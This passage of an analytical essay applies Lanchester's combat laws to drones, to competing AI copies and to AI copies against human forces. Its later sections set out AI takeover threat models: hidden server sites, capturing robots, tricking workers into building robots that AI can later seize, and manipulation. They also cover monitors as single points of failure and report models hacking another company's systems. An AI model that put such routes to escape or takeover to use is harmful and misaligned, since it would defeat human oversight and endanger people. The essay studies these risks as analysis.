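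MacKay's measure for mixed forces shows why such drones might be useful. Suppose an air force has 100 fighters, each with nine times a drone's kill rate, and fighters and drones are equally easy to destroy. With a drone's kill rate set at 1, the fighters alone have a strength of 90,000. Adding 200 drones raises this to 330,000 if the enemy spreads its fire evenly. At the price ratio of 4.7, the same money would instead buy about 43 more fighters and raise the strength to only about 183,000.

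If the enemy can recognise the fighters and destroy them first, the mixed force is worth only 170,000, and the extra fighters are a slightly better purchase. The drones' value therefore depends partly on whether they can pass for fighters on enemy radar or pose too great a threat to ignore.

### Massed drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides much more evidence about cheap drones, but the drones there mainly attack soldiers, vehicles and fixed targets, and few have to fight an advanced aircraft.

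NDTV's 2026 opinion column *America's Battlefield Dominance Is Under Serious Threat* puts Ukraine's output at 4 million drones a year. The US Army buys 50,000 a year and plans to buy 340,000 in 2027. The column attributes the overwhelming majority of Russian casualties to drones and estimates that Ukraine kills 10,000 Russian soldiers a month. Ukraine therefore launches at least 33 drones for each Russian soldier killed. This ratio understates what drones achieve, because they also wound soldiers, destroy equipment and carry out reconnaissance.

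In *Imagining the Drone Air Force*, a post on his personal blog, Vernon puts the success rate of small attack drones at 10 to 50 per cent and notes that many targets need several hits. A target that needs three hits would take 6 to 30 drones on average. Vernon still considers the cost favourable and compares it to that of artillery shells. He also finds that small battery-powered drones have changed short-range, low-speed missions much more than long-range ones, which is a reason not to apply their success directly to air combat.

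Ukrainian units do have drones with longer ranges. Xen and Creedican report in *The Arsenal of Autonomy* that dedicated drone battalions typically reach targets up to 80 kilometres away and sometimes 300, while specialised teams strike at more than 1,500 kilometres. But a drone that can reach a distant fixed target may still be too slow to catch a fighter.

### How far people still fly the drones

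Burdette and colleagues' cost argument assumes that AI can take over from pilots. People still do much of the flying in Ukraine, usually from the ground. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) describes the low-cost drones in Ukraine as semi-autonomous. Xen and Creedican report that front-line battalions control small quadcopters by radio or fibre-optic cable, and that swarming, in which drones coordinate with each other, is only beginning.

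Jamming gives both sides a strong reason to automate more of the flight, because a jammer can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator. One solution is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, whose signal a jammer cannot block. Another is onboard software that steers the drone for the last part of its flight, so that it no longer needs the radio link there, even if a person has chosen the target.

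The need for operators also limits how many drones can fight at once. Xen and Creedican propose battalions that could use 50 to 100 drones simultaneously and keep thousands more in stock. If a battalion had 3,000 reusable drones but could fly only 100 at a time, the formula for the tanks at Ein-A-Tinna would give it about one-fifteenth of the fighting strength it would have if it could fly all 3,000 together. Extra drones would let it fight for longer, but its strength would grow only in proportion to their number. If AI let one person direct hundreds of drones, a larger stock could also allow a larger attack, and the square law might apply.

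Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that autonomy alone would not win this kind of war, which also requires communications networks, systems for processing combat data, industrial capacity and resistance to jamming. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, are more optimistic about what large numbers of cheap drones can do. They argue that each drone needs to be good enough only for its own part of a mission, and that such drones could help the United States defeat a major power with larger forces. In that case, cheap drones would make up for the American shortage of numbers.

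### One-way drones and interceptors

Many of the drones in Ukraine and Iran are one-way weapons that destroy themselves when they hit a target. Each can make at most one successful attack, so surviving longer does not let it destroy more enemies. This removes one of the two benefits of greater numbers under the square law. If a fifth of the drones succeed, 1,000 drones hit 200 targets and 2,000 hit 400. Their effect grows in proportion to their numbers, as under the linear law.

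Air defences can change how much an attacker gains from greater numbers. Suppose that a defender can shoot down 80 drones in a single raid. If the attacker sends 100, 20 get through, and if it sends 200, 120 get through. Doubling the raid multiplies its effect by six, which is more than the fourfold gain under the square law. But doubling a raid from 40 drones to 80 still gets none through, and doubling a very large raid only roughly doubles its effect, so no single exponent describes all three cases.

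NDTV's column puts the cost of shooting down an Iranian Shahed drone with a Patriot missile at about $4 million, while the drone costs between $7,000 and $35,000. The defender therefore spends about 110 to 570 times as much as the attacker. An interception can still be worthwhile if the drone would otherwise destroy a $300 million aircraft. But after the war with Iran began, the United States used about half its Patriot missiles, which will take years to replace.

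Cheaper interceptors would remove much of the attacker's cost advantage from one-way drones, because both sides could then have large numbers. In November 2025, NATO demonstrated one such system in Poland, the AI-powered Merops, which uses drones to shoot down drones.

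## Many AI copies against fewer, stronger AI systems

Anyone with a trained AI model can run another copy (a running instance of the model) by paying for more computing power, whereas an air force has to build each drone. The same budget can run many copies of a cheap model or fewer copies of a better one. Lanchester's laws can be used to calculate how much better the expensive model has to be to match the more numerous cheap copies, but only if opposing copies can destroy each other and the efforts of copies on the same side add up.

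### Two sides with the same budget

Suppose that each side can spend an amount C per hour, and that one copy costs c per hour to run. A side then has C/c copies, and its fighting strength is:

linear law: a × C/c

square law: a × (C/c)²

Both sides have the same C, so it cancels out. If each copy of one model uses m times as much of C as each copy of the other, its side can run 1/m as many copies. To match the other side, each of those copies needs m times the quality under the linear law, m² times under the square law, and mᵏ times under a general numbers exponent k.

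List prices give a rough idea of m. AI companies usually charge per million tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. According to CNA's *Anthropic rolls out second Claude 5.5 model as it builds toward IPO*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, while Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger Anthropic model, costs $4 and $20. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists that model at $2 and $10, the more capable GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. Neither company relates its prices to combat, so the calculation in this table is only an illustration.

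| Stronger model | Cheaper model | Price ratio | Quality ratio for parity, linear law | Exponent of 1.5 | Square law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 5 | 11 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The last row is the least believable, because a copy of a very weak model may be unable to harm a strong opponent at all. Its kill rate would then be zero, and no number of copies would help.

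Under the square law, even a modest price cut substantially lowers the quality a stronger system needs to match more numerous, weaker ones. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* reports that Opus 5.5 costs 20 per cent less per token than its predecessor. On an equal budget, Opus 5.5 needs 4 times the quality of Sonnet 5.5 to match it, down from 6.25 times at the old price.

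Token prices measure the cost of a copy only if both models use tokens at the same rate, and they often do not. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 gets faster without a price hike* (2026), Sonnet 5.5 costs less per task than Opus 5.5 when Sonnet runs at low effort. At high effort, Sonnet can produce results about as good as those of Opus, but it then costs about as much. If the two cost the same to run, m is 1 and the model with cheaper tokens has no advantage in numbers.

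The cost gap between OpenAI's models also varies by test. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* gives the company's own results. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about a seventh as much per task as Astra on a test of computer use. On a test of scientific work, it cost $5.47 against Astra's $23.80, a ratio of 4.4. If these ratios held for the hourly cost of a copy, Astra would need 19 to 49 times Sol's quality to match the same spending on Sol under the square law. List prices include the seller's profit, so a company that runs its own models would need different figures.

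### A faster copy or a second copy

A copy that works twice as fast can do twice the damage per hour, but it may be no harder to destroy. If so, the extra speed doubles its side's fighting strength under either law. Adding a second copy at the original speed also doubles that strength under the linear law, but quadruples it under the square law, because it doubles both the damage per hour and the number of targets the enemy must destroy. A single copy would have to work four times as fast to match two copies under the square law.

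Companies charge extra for speed. According to the Free Press Journal, the faster mode of Opus 5.5 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, twice the standard rate. A copy that works twice as fast would also use twice as many tokens per hour, so it would cost four times as much per hour. It would have twice the strength of a standard copy. The same money would run four standard copies, which together have 16 times the strength of one under the square law and four times under the linear law.

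Business Today also reports that OpenAI plans an "Ultrafast" version of GPT-6.1 Sol that generates tokens up to eight times as fast. If its attack also rose eightfold, one such copy would match √8, or about 2.8, ordinary copies under the square law. It would use eight times as many tokens per hour, so it would be good value only if the price per token were about a third of the ordinary price or less.

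The attack rate may not rise that much. A copy that spends half its time waiting for other computers to respond would work only 1.8 times as fast if it generated tokens eight times as fast.

Speed is worth more if it also helps a copy survive, for example by letting it repair damage before the enemy can exploit it. Under the square law, doubling both attack and toughness quadruples quality, which is as good as adding a second copy. Speed also has a clear advantage over a second copy when each step of a task depends on the one before, because the second copy then has little to do.

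### Chance when one copy faces several

Lanchester's equations always predict the same winner for the same forces, but luck matters when only a few units fight. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* replaces the equations' smooth losses with single kills. Which side makes each kill is random, with odds that depend on each side's kill rate at that moment.

Suppose that one strong copy has a kill rate of g and faces N weaker copies, each with a kill rate of r. When k opponents are left, the strong copy makes the next kill with probability

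g / (g + kr)

It wins only if it makes every kill, so its chance of winning is the product of these probabilities for k from N down to 1. If it is nine times as good as each of three opponents, the result is:

9/12 × 9/11 × 9/10 ≈ 0.55

The square law predicts a draw here, because 9 × 1² equals 3². In the random version, one side has to win, and the strong copy wins about 55 per cent of the time.

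| Weaker opponents | Chance of winning if N times as good | Chance of winning if N² times as good |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 53% |
| 3 | 23% | 55% |
| 5 | 10% | 57% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 59% |

For example, one copy of Opus 5.5 costs about as much as two copies of Sonnet 5.5 at list prices. If Opus were twice as good as Sonnet, one copy would beat two copies of Sonnet a third of the time. If GPT-6 Astra were five times as good as GPT-6.1 Sol, one copy would beat five copies of Sol a tenth of the time.

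The chances in the last column rise towards 61 per cent as N grows. At parity, many weaker opponents together average half a kill in the time the strong copy needs to destroy them all, so the probability that they make none is about 61 per cent.

These figures assume that all the opponents attack together. If three came one at a time, a copy nine times as good as each would beat all of them with probability (9/10)³, or 73 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance against three attacking together, the strong copy needs about 56 times the quality of each, more than six times the parity value.

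A weaker side can also win by luck when both sides have several units. In one example from *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*, six units face five that are twice as good. The six have a fighting strength of 36 against the five's 50, but win about 31 per cent of the time.

Luck matters much less in large battles. Twelve copies beat 10 equally good ones 77 per cent of the time, while 120 beat 100 about 99 per cent of the time. But even large battles can differ from the equations when the sides are evenly matched. If 1,000 copies fight 1,000 identical ones, the equations predict that both sides shrink to nothing together, but in the random version the winner has about 187 copies left on average.

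*Discrete Lanchester attrition models* (2024) considers what happens if a side surrenders once it is a certain number of units behind. This rule makes sense when units are equally good, but it would not suit one strong copy facing three weak ones, because a threshold of two units would make the strong copy surrender before the fight began.

### Whether copies add up

The square law assumes that twice as many copies do twice the damage per hour, so p is 1 in Bracken's general equations. If doubling the copies raises the damage by only 41 per cent, p falls to 0.5 and k falls from 2 to 1.5, provided that q stays at 0. If extra copies add no damage, p is 0 and k is 1. The extra copies still have some value, because the enemy has to spend time destroying them.

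Researchers have measured how well copies work together on ordinary tasks. They usually study agents, which are copies that can use tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In some teams the agents worked independently, while in others they discussed the problem, reported to a coordinator or did both. Every team had the same computing budget as the single agent.

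The results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. Different agents could study company filings, news and business operations at the same time, and the coordinator combined their findings. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object. A team with a coordinator wasted effort by assigning one agent to look up the recipe and another to check materials that all the agents could already see.

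Averaged over all tasks and team types, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than a single agent with the same total budget. This may be because the copies' contributions add up, or because the single agent gained little from having the whole budget to itself. The number of agents, from one to four, had no significant effect on its own.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. Their study used models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models exceed this threshold on more tasks, so they may benefit less from extra agents on the same tasks. But even a strong model may fall below the threshold on harder tasks.

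Coordination takes up much of a team's effort. To match a single agent's performance, independent agents used 58 per cent more tokens, teams with a coordinator used 285 per cent more, and teams that combined a coordinator with direct discussion used 515 per cent more. If copies in a battle had the same overhead as the teams with a coordinator, each would do only about 26 per cent as much damage per token. They would still give the enemy as many targets, so their fighting strength would fall to about 26 per cent of its previous level under either law. Under the square law, this is like losing about half the copies. Like the support work in MacKay's model, coordination is worthwhile only if it makes the fighters sufficiently more effective.

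Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested larger teams. They had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications, such as an online shop or a library system, and counted the tokens the agents used. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and then rose. The paper's title, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, refers to an old observation that adding people to a software project can make the team less productive.

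This does not make eight the best team size, because the total number of tokens used for the same job rose with every increase in team size. When more agents share a task, each has less to do, so tokens per agent can fall even if the team is wasting effort. Wu and colleagues did not measure in this experiment whether larger teams produced better software.

They attribute the rising cost to coordination. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might need to communicate, which is 28 pairs for 8 agents and 496 for 32. A team can avoid most of these links by sending messages through a coordinator. When Wu and colleagues organised agents this way, the quality of the work and the number of tokens used were competitive with those of other systems, but the agents took longer to finish. A delay may not matter much when building a website, but it would lower the kill rate in a battle.

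Much larger groups can sometimes work efficiently. *Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration* (2025) describes a system whose performance grew almost in proportion to numbers up to 500 agents, with coordination taking less than 10 per cent of computing time. Beyond that, the agents spent most of their time reaching agreement, and people sometimes had to break deadlocks. The success rate fell from 95 per cent with 10 agents to 86 per cent with 500 and 84 per cent with 1,000. If output were otherwise proportional to numbers, 500 agents would achieve about 45 times as much as 10, instead of 50 times. That corresponds to a p of about 0.97, close to the square law's assumption.

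These findings may be compatible, because the tasks and the ways of organising the agents differ. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also argues that performance depends on how agents divide their roles and share information, as well as on their number. In a digital battle, copies might need little coordination to attack thousands of separate machines, but extra copies would add much less if breaking into one well-defended system required a long series of steps in order.

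Companies already run far more agents than these experiments used. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. This figure shows that a company can run tens of thousands of copies at once. It doesn't show how many were working on the same problem, so it isn't evidence that they could act as one force.

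### Weaknesses that copies share

Unlike soldiers with the same training, who still differ in many ways, copies of an AI model have the same weaknesses unless their instructions or tools differ. If one copy makes a mistake, the others may well make it too. Kim and colleagues found that independent agents duplicated errors because nobody checked their work. On a measure of the extra work that errors caused, where a single agent scores 1, independent agents scored 17.2 and teams with a coordinator scored 4.4. The effect on final results was much smaller, with teams failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

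These experiments did not include an opponent looking for weaknesses. In a battle, an enemy might find an input that makes one copy stop working or follow the enemy's instructions, and then use it against every other copy. Lanchester's equations do not account for this, because they assume that destroying each additional unit takes more effort.

Suppose that one side fields 1,000 AI copies, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing during a battle. If the failures are independent, the side will usually lose between 4 and 16 copies. If they all come from one shared flaw, the side has a 99 per cent chance of losing none and a 1 per cent chance of losing all 1,000. The average loss is ten copies in both cases, but with a shared flaw, adding more copies does not reduce the chance of losing them all.

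A side could reduce this risk by running two different models. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance of losing everything would fall to 1 in 10,000, while the chance of losing half the force would be about 2 per cent. Under the square law, losing half the force would leave only a quarter of its fighting strength. Two models from the same company, or with similar training data, might share a flaw.

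Stronger copies also share flaws, since they are usually identical to each other. But shared flaws are a greater threat to a side that relies on numbers, because much of the benefit of numbers comes from making the enemy destroy many targets one by one.

Copies can also depend on the same equipment. Mint reports that an online monitor checks every action by agents on Anthropic's platform before they can carry it out. In August, it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Anthropic uses the monitor for safety, but an opponent who gained control of such a system might be able to stop thousands of copies at once. A coordinator reduces communication between copies but creates a similar weak point.

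### Which digital contests wear both sides down

Lanchester's laws apply when each side's units destroy the other's and every loss weakens the side that suffers it. Two groups of AI copies trying to shut each other down on the same network could come close to this. So could two groups that control drones, although if the copies were safe in a distant data centre, the drones would be the units.

Even when copies can shut each other down, the losses may not last, because an owner who still has the computers and the trained model can start new copies. If the enemy destroys 10 copies a minute and the owner can restart 20, the force never runs out. The reinforcement term Engel used for the landings at Iwo Jima could represent these restarts, and the battle would then depend on how quickly each side restarts its copies. To weaken the other side permanently, an attacker would have to disable the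 computers, take over the accounts that pay for them or cut off access to the model.

Many digital contests do not involve destroying the other side's copies at all. When two sides race to find the same software flaw, for instance, the first to find it wins. If each copy searches independently and has a constant chance of success per hour, the probability that side A wins the race is

aA / (aA + bB)

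where a and b are now the rates at which single copies find the flaw. Doubling the number of copies has the same effect as doubling their quality, as under the linear law. If side A has 1,000 copies and side B has 500 that are three times as good, side A wins 40 per cent of the time. The result would be worse for side A if its identical copies kept searching the same places.

Break-ins are often one-sided in a different way. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A defender can stop such an intrusion by fixing the vulnerability, without destroying any of the attacker's copies.

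The square law does not describe attempts by AI copies to break in, whether they are independent or all use the same method. If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent with 100 attempts and about 87 per cent with 200. If the copies all try the same method and it does not work, 200 attempts are no better than one.

AI copies that write software, do research or try to persuade people may compete with another company's copies, but they do not usually destroy each other. More copies can still produce more, and coordination costs matter. But the larger group lacks the second advantage that numbers give under the square law, which is that a larger force spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

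### Why a benchmark score is not a kill rate

Published test scores do not provide the quality ratio needed to calculate whether many AI copies would defeat fewer, stronger systems. A benchmark usually measures how many tasks a model completes correctly, with no opponent trying to stop it. Quality in Lanchester's laws is a kill rate, the speed at which a unit destroys enemies, which also depends on how hard those enemies are to destroy.

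Different benchmarks can give very different quality ratios for the same two models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, compared with 10.3 per cent for the earlier Sonnet 5. The ratio of those scores is 6.9. On GDPval-AA, a test of office and professional work, Help Net Security gives scores of 1,844 for Sonnet 5.5 and 1,449 for Sonnet 5, a ratio of 1.3. Neither ratio shows how many copies of Sonnet 5 one copy of Sonnet 5.5 could defeat.

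Models with similar scores can also differ in ways that would matter in a fight. Opus 5.5 scored only two points higher than Sonnet 5.5 on GDPval-AA. If these scores were treated as kill rates, the two models would be almost equal, and Opus would fall far short of the fourfold advantage in quality that it needs under the square law to justify its price. But if Opus could find a way into a system that Sonnet could never enter, its advantage in attacking that system would be much greater than one would expect from the scores.

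Kim and colleagues found that a model's score on a general "Intelligence Index" was a weak guide to how well it carried out multi-step tasks, even without an enemy. Across nine models working as single agents, the correlation between the index and average performance was 0.45.

An experiment like the one with termites would give a better measurement. Researchers could have 20 copies of a strong model fight 20, 40 and 80 copies of a weaker one on an isolated network, count the losses on each side and prevent either side from restarting copies. The change in the exchange ratio at different odds would show which law fits better. It would also give a quality ratio for the two models, although a different network or set of tools could change that ratio.

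## AI copies against human forces

Some expect that humanity's numbers, about eight billion people, would protect it in a conflict with AI systems. Others reply that anyone who controls an AI system can copy it, so the AI side could soon outnumber the human side. Lanchester's laws address one part of this dispute, which is how much the extra copies would add to the AI side's strength if the two sides fought by destroying each other's units.

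### How many copies could run

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems could win a fight against humanity if they coordinated, even if each was no more capable than a skilled person. He left aside whether they would want to attack.

His estimate of their numbers relies on the fact that developing an AI system takes far more computing than running it. He assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ calculations and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ per second. The computing used for training could then run copies for a total of

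10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

which is enough for 300 million copies to run for a year each. Karnofsky compares this to the US armed forces, which have less than a hundredth as many active and reserve personnel.

Even so, working-age people would outnumber these first copies by 10 or 20 to one. If every person and every copy counted as one unit, each copy would need 10 to 20 times a person's quality for the two sides to be evenly matched under the linear law, and 100 to 400 times under the square law. Karnofsky calls the initial number of copies a starting point. He expects the copies to earn money, rent more hardware and learn to use it more efficiently, which could bring their numbers into the billions.

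AISafety.info's *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI* argues that people would probably lack an advantage in "effective numbers", because AI systems think faster, can copy themselves and would find it easier to cooperate than people with different motives. It estimates that a computer able to train one such system could run several million copies of it. It also cites Karnofsky's figure, which is about a hundred times higher.

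Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects millions of AI copies by about 2027, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compares them to a country of 50 million geniuses. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts about a million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027, thinking 50 times as fast as people and using 6 per cent of a leading company's computing power.

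A million copies running at 50 times human speed can do as much thinking as 50 million people, but they would be a weaker fighting force. If the speed made each copy 50 times as deadly but no tougher, the million would match only about 7 million ordinary units under the square law.

More recent estimates start from existing hardware. In October 2025, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 7 million workers on tasks its models could do. OpenAI's models were generating about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking for eight hours produces the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, so the models' output would match that of 80 million people. But on software tasks, GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a person's daily work, which reduces the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24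 million people. After combining the two methods, Epoch AI gave a 90 per cent range of 400,000 to 300 million workers.

These "digital workers" are units of output, not running copies, so a single copy that works day and night at several times human speed counts as many workers.

A year later, Epoch AI estimated how many agents could run at the same time. According to the summary in *Economic impact of AI*, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open models. These figures are for the whole world's supply, not one company's. The estimate for the most advanced models is close to an older guess by Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *Counting AGIs*, of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

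*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) ("Total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year") reports Epoch AI's estimate that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. However, a leading chip achieved only about half its calculated capacity in a test with one model, so estimates based on specifications may be too high.

### Which of the copies are units

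A soldier and an AI copy in a distant data centre cannot shoot each other, so only the machines the copy controls count as units. If a million copies direct 10,000 armed machines, their side has 10,000 units.

The other 990,000 copies could still study sensor data, plan attacks or look for weaknesses in the enemy's defences, much like the support troops in MacKay's model. This work would raise the quality of the machines. But 10,000 machines would need 100 times the quality to match a million under the linear law, and 10,000 times the quality under the square law.

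Faster thinking alone would not provide that. Suppose a machine takes ten seconds to find a target, decide what to do and fire, and the decision takes one of those seconds. Thinking 50 times as fast would raise its rate of fire by only about 11 per cent. Amodei also notes that the speed at which the physical world responds may limit fast copies. Better planning could matter more, especially if it let the machines fight the enemy's forces one part at a time.

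A single attack could also disable many copies. Karnofsky acknowledges that people could shut down or attack the few places where most of the servers are, once they recognised the threat. A hundred million copies might offer only a few dozen targets. He thinks the AI systems would need secure headquarters, which they could hide, spread over many sites or rent through human allies. How hard the copies were to destroy would depend more on the number and protection of these sites than on the number of copies.

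AI systems might also gain units by capturing them. Amodei answers the objection that AI has no body partly by noting that it could take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars. Capturing a machine helps more than destroying it, because it adds to one side's numbers as well as reducing the other's. If each side has 1,000 equally good machines, destroying 100 of the enemy's gives a side 1.23 times the enemy's fighting strength under the square law, while capturing 100 gives it 1.49 times.

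### Soldiers against machines

Suppose 20 million soldiers, roughly the world's active forces, fight a smaller number of armed machines. The table shows how good each machine has to be, relative to a soldier, for the sides to be evenly matched.

| Armed machines | Quality ratio for parity, linear law | Quality ratio for parity, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 4,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 40,000 |
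| 1 million | 20 | 400 |
| 10 million | 2 | 4 |

Current production is near the upper rows. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots in 2025. The wheeled robots outnumber the soldiers, but most of them are vacuum cleaners and add no fighting strength.

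The last column assumes that all 20 million soldiers can fight at once, which is unrealistic because they belong to many armies, are spread around the world and include many support troops. If a million machines met 20 armies of a million soldiers one after another, the quality ratio they needed would fall from 400 to 20, the same as under the linear law. With an exponent of 1.5, as in Osipov's battles, the machines would need a quality ratio of about 89 against all 20 million soldiers at once.

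A soldier is also an awkward unit for this comparison because armies fight with tanks, aircraft and drones, and human forces would probably have AI systems of their own. The required quality ratio is measured against a soldier with a share of all that equipment, so a robot that could easily beat a lone rifleman might still fall far short of that ratio.

### When production replaces losses

The table also leaves out replacements, which can matter more than starting numbers. Engel's term for the American reinforcements at Iwo Jima can represent the output of factories. Let P be the number of new units side A receives per day and Q the number side B receives:

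dA/dt = P − bB

dB/dt = Q − aA

Suppose first that only side A has replacements, so Q is zero. The first equation can then take the form

dA/dt = −b(B − P/b)

Here P/b is the number of enemy units whose kills production exactly replaces. Since P/b is constant, subtracting it from B does not change how fast B falls. The equations are therefore those of the ordinary square law, with B − P/b in place of B, and the sides are at parity when

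aA² = b(B − P/b)²

If P is at least bB at the start, side A replaces its losses as fast as the enemy can inflict them. Its numbers never fall, while side B shrinks and does less damage every day. Side A wins however small it was at first, as long as it had some units and can keep up production.

For example, suppose 100 machines fight 1,000 soldiers, and every unit destroys 0.01 of an enemy per day. Without production, the machines have 1 per cent of the soldiers' strength. If a factory supplies nine machines a day, it offsets the fire of 900 soldiers, and the 100 machines are evenly matched with the remaining 100. With ten a day, the machines destroy all the soldiers in about 300 days. The factory builds about 3,000 machines in that time and the soldiers destroy about 2,100, so the machines win despite losing more than two machines for every soldier they destroy.

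Replacements for the soldiers would change this result. They reduce side A's effective numbers by Q/a, just as side A's production reduces side B's. One new soldier a day would offset the fire of all 100 original machines. If the factory also supplied ten machines a day, both sides' numbers would stay constant.

Under unaimed fire, a force loses units more slowly as it shrinks, so even slow production eventually replaces them as fast as the enemy destroys them. The remaining force may be small, but the enemy cannot destroy it completely without stopping production.

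Machines that build more machines might not give the same advantage as a protected factory, because their production rises and falls with the size of the force, and an early defeat also destroys the means of recovery. Growth can make up for a small start only if it is fast compared with the fighting. With the same kill rates and no replacements for the soldiers, a force of machines that doubles every six months needs to start with about 83 machines for every 100 soldiers to reach parity, while one that doubles every ten days needs only about 14.

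### Copying software, building machines and training soldiers

The AI side can copy its software to a new machine almost at once, so if the enemy destroys a machine, its replacement starts with the same skill. When a human crew is killed, its experience is lost, so the quality of human forces may fall in a long war as recruits replace veterans. An air force that runs short of trained pilots can decline in this way.

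Chips and machines take longer to replace than software. Denain and Rivière estimate that, with unlimited funding, a new robot factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The robots' joints also need precision gears, and the world's entire current supply of the scarcest types would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

Past wars show that production can accelerate, though not immediately. US fighter output grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and by a factor of 2.8 a year afterwards. The US took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Workshops in Ukraine increased drone production much faster because they did not need large factories at first.

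A country with trained reserves can sometimes replace soldiers more easily than machines, but training new soldiers takes months, and the number of people who will reach adulthood in the next 18 years is already largely fixed. Epoch AI draws a similar contrast for the economy, where companies can double the number of AI chips in a year but nobody can double the human population.

If each soldier puts 0.01 machines out of action per day, close to the American kill rate at Iwo Jima, then dividing the daily output of machines by 0.01 gives the number of soldiers whose fire that output offsets.

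| Humanoid robots built per year | Soldiers whose fire production offsets |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | about 4,400 |
| 500,000 | about 137,000 |
| 10 million | about 2.7 million |
| 1 billion | about 274 million |

The first row is the estimated output for 2025, and the second is the limit from the current supply of gears. Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million robots a year plausible by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027, assuming that people still run the factories. The last row comes from a commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up?*, who guesses that output could reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence. The commenter admits that some of the reasoning is loose, and no industry has grown nearly that fast from a comparable base.

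The outcome depends on how fast factories build robots. At current output (the first row), a modest army could destroy humanoid robots faster than factories replace them, but at a billion a year (the last row), all the world's armies together could not. These calculations assume that every robot is armed and reaches the battle, and that the robots are as hard to destroy as the Japanese defenders were. If the robots were three times as easy to destroy, production would offset a third as many soldiers.

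An enemy can also attack production. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a first phase in which AI systems direct human workers and a later phase in which robots replace them. Denain and Rivière calculate that building 10 million humanoid robots a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. If a conflict began in the first phase, the AI side would need human workers to replace its losses, and they could refuse to work. Karnofsky suggests a way around this, in which people build robots without knowing that AI systems can later take them over.

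### Whether a count of copies decides anything

Neither Karnofsky nor AISafety.info uses Lanchester's laws, and Amodei does not use them for his comparison with a country of geniuses. Karnofsky argues that "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". Including resources makes his argument stronger than a simple count, because AI copies could use money and factories to build machines. But the argument depends on most AI systems joining the same side. He considers the objection that AI systems held by different companies and governments would balance each other, and replies that this would not help if the systems coordinated against people. It could still help if many of them stayed loyal to their owners.

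Some people think numbers would hardly matter, because a sufficiently intelligent AI system could win without a long fight. Karnofsky, summarising the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a system that might improve itself, break into computers around the world, manipulate people and design weapons that existing armies could not resist. It would also avoid any attack that people could detect and stop.

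Lanchester's laws assume that the two sides wear each other down, which on this view would not happen. If people do not know that they are under attack, or their weapons have no effect, their kill rate is zero and extra soldiers add nothing to their fighting strength. A biological weapon that spreads by itself also falls outside the equations, because the attacker does not have to destroy each target separately. The conclusion depends on the claim that AI systems could gain such abilities before anyone stopped them.

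AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which challenges the argument that AI poses an existential risk, describes two ways superhuman AI might overpower humanity. It could destroy humanity rapidly through superior technology or strategy, or gain control gradually because it can acquire power and resources more easily than people can. The gradual route need not involve any battle, so a larger army would not protect people against it.

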